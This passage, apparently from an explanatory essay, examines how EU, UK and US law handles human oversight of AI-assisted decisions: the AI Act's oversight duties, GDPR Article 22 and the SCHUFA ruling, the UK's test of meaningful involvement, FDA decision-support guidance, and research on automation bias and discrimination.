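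Being aware of automation bias protects against it only modestly, since Skitka's training about it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Detecting malfunctions can be harder still, and few participants in the heart-sound trial noticed that the AI was getting worse. A provider could give overseers every ability on Article 14's list and still sell a system whose errors they miss. Regulators could use the word "effectively" to ask for proof that oversight works, but Article 14 does not specify what would count as proof.

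The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate checks prevent one person from countersigning the other's decision, but both people still start from the system's match and look at the same two similar faces. If each would accept a false match 20% of the time, both would accept it 4% of the time if their errors were independent, but 12% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The second check can be waived in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

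*Article 26* of the EU AI Act gives deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, their own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, suspend its use and alert the authorities. They must also tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them, and keep its logs for at least six months.

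These duties cover much of what a reviewer needs to challenge the AI. They do not mention time for review, though "support" could include it. The logs are of limited use because the Act does not require anyone to record what the overseer thought before seeing the AI's answer. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often cite an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Such a chart shows who is responsible for reviewing the AI's output, but not whether that person has ever overruled it.

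Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the assessment must cover human oversight measures. The European Commission is accepting comments on a draft questionnaire for the assessment until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. An organisation could describe its review procedure accurately in the assessment without knowing how many errors the procedure catches.

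None of the duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before a cut-off date are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

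It is also unclear what will count as compliance. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk, leaving the requirements to later guidelines. Companies can gain a legal presumption of compliance by following official technical standards, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management in companies that provide AI systems. The others, originally due in April 2025, were still in development.

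### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

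The word "solely" seems to let a lender avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

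The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law if only the lender's action counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court of Justice closed the gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person.

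The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the Court relied on the German court's description, in which a poor score nearly always led to a refusal. Agreement between decisions and scores is an imperfect measure of reliance, however, because a loan officer may reach the same conclusion as the score for independent reasons. The invented example below shows two lenders that each decide 100 applications.

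| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff would have agreed with the score anyway | 90 | 50 |
| Staff disagreed at first but followed the score | 5 | 45 |
| Staff disagreed and overrode it | 5 | 5 |
| Final decisions that match the score | 95% | 95% |
| Disagreements in which the score prevailed | 50% | 90% |

Lender B's staff depend on the score far more than Lender A's, but no one could tell this from the final decisions alone. To show that its staff make the decisions themselves, a lender would need to record their views before they see the score. A lender could make its decisions match the score less often by having staff override it at random, but that would make the decisions noisier without making them fairer.

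The GDPR requires the organisation that controls personal data to be able to show that it handles the data lawfully and fairly. An applicant who suspects that a lender's staff approved a score without properly reviewing it therefore does not have to supply all the evidence herself, although she may find it hard to learn how the staff work. The judgment also depends on how much the lender relies on the score, not on how accurate the score is, so Article 22 can apply even to a very accurate score.

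The Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in a package of changes to data law, separate from the amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the proposal would turn the right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that this would weaken a safeguard and give companies much more discretion.

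### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can set out in regulations which kinds of involvement count. The new provisions took effect in February 2026.

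The Act also allows more automated decisions than before. Organisations can make them on most of the usual legal grounds if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. An employer has less reason to add a token reviewer to avoid the rules, because it can automate the decision openly with these safeguards. But a person may then consider the case only if someone complains, and people who don't realise a decision was wrong are unlikely to complain.

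The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already said in its guidance on AI that, for their involvement to be real, reviewers should actively assess the recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject it. If they routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated.

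That comes closer than the AI Act to requiring evidence, because an organisation has to look at what its reviewers do. A high rate of agreement is still ambiguous, for the same reason as in the table of lenders. It should prompt an investigation, preferably one that includes cases where the AI was wrong.

### Clinical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a device. To qualify for this exclusion, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must use medical information to advise a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently instead of relying primarily on them.

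In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, the FDA used automation bias to help determine which software counts as a medical device. It warned that clinicians are more likely to rely too heavily on software that gives one specific answer instead of several options, and that the risk increases when they must act urgently. Software that gave a single answer or supported urgent decisions generally counted as a device.

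The FDA issued a more permissive version in January 2026. It said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the remaining conditions. This spares developers from inventing alternatives that no doctor would choose, but it makes the clinician's review more important. The legal condition is only that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, and it does not require anyone to test whether they do. Few participants in the experiment with photographs of meals made even a simple check of this kind.

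Software that reads X-rays or mammograms cannot qualify for the exclusion, because it analyses images. Separate FDA guidance on software that marks suspicious areas for radiologists recommends studies in which several readers interpret the same images with and without the software. These studies measure how accurate the radiologist and the software are together, which is what matters to patients. Not every imaging tool goes through such a study, since manufacturers can often rely on tests of the software alone. A study before approval also can't show how radiologists will use the tool years later in a busy clinic.

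### Evidence, noise and the burden of proof

The rules differ in how much they ask organisations to find out about human review.

| Rule | Must anyone show that reviewers catch errors? | Must anyone measure noise? | Who has to show compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not explicitly | No | The provider for the design, the deployer for its use |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No set test | No | The organisation in control of the data |
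| UK rules on automated decisions | No set test, though routine agreement raises doubts | No | The organisation in control of the data |
| FDA exclusion for decision support | No | No | The developer, if the FDA questions its status |
| FDA guidance on software that marks images | Yes, where a reader study is part of the evidence | Partly, because the study has to allow for differences between readers | The manufacturer |

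The AI Act separately requires high-risk systems to be accurate and providers to declare how accurate their systems are. Those figures measure the system alone, so a bank could not use them to learn whether its loan officers accept the system's mistakes or replace its good answers with worse ones. American guidance on "effective challenge" in banks also concentrates on the model.

Almost none of these rules cover noise, even though it is often easier to measure than accuracy. A regulator could ask a bank to run a noise audit of its loan officers, with and without the score, to show whether an applicant's chances depended on which officer reviewed the application. Applicants cannot find this out by using their right to contest a decision, because each sees only one decision.

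### Can human oversight make a bad tool look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies and found that they relied on people in three main ways. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials could override the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green's first objection is that the evidence gives little reason to believe people can do what these policies expect.

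His second objection follows from the first. A government that assumes officials will catch an algorithm's mistakes can justify using a tool that it would otherwise have to reject as unreliable or unfair. Oversight then legitimises the tool without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the front-line official who approved the output, although the agency chose the tool and its supplier built it.

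Green would shift the burden to institutions by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then review and approve the plan. The claims office, for example, would test the tool on files with known errors before relying on handlers to find errors.

People sometimes catch mistakes, as child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did with faulty risk scores. This doesn't contradict Green's argument, because he calls for evidence about each kind of oversight and doesn't assume that people always fail. But the case shows that a government should not respond to his criticism by simply removing the human reviewer.

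Besides accuracy, defenders of oversight value it because it gives an affected person someone who can hear their side and identifies a human who is accountable for the decision. Being heard is a benefit even when the reviewer rarely changes the result, though people may feel deceived if they learn that the reviewer had no time to listen. Accountability is harder to defend against Green, who objects to holding people accountable when they lack the means to find errors. Article 26 reduces this problem by requiring that reviewers have authority, training and support, but the organisation decides how much of each is enough.

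Another reply is that the law no longer excuses a tool because a person supervises it. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system remains high-risk whoever supervises it, and the duties on accuracy and risk management apply alongside the human oversight requirement in Article 14. Similarly, under the SCHUFA judgment on the GDPR, a credit agency can't avoid responsibility just because somebody else issues the refusal. These points weaken Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools, but they don't answer his first objection, because neither law requires a test of whether the overseers succeed.

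In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's own research centre tested human oversight by asking about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some saw recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the first.

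Participants showed less gender bias in decisions made with the fair AI, although their own biases still affected the decisions. In this experiment, improving the tool did more to reduce gender bias than having a professional oversee the less fair one. Participants said in interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI. An experiment with invented applicants cannot show what years of training and monitoring under Article 26 would add, but it does not support the idea that the power to override is enough.

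Discrimination is also difficult to see one case at a time. Suppose a credit tool scores women 5 points too low, and the scores of otherwise similar applicants have a standard deviation of 20. A loan officer who sees one woman's score of 60 cannot know that it should be 65. Someone would have to compare about 128 women with 128 similar men before a gap of 5 points reached two standard errors. An organisation can make that comparison from its records, even if no loan officer has become suspicious.
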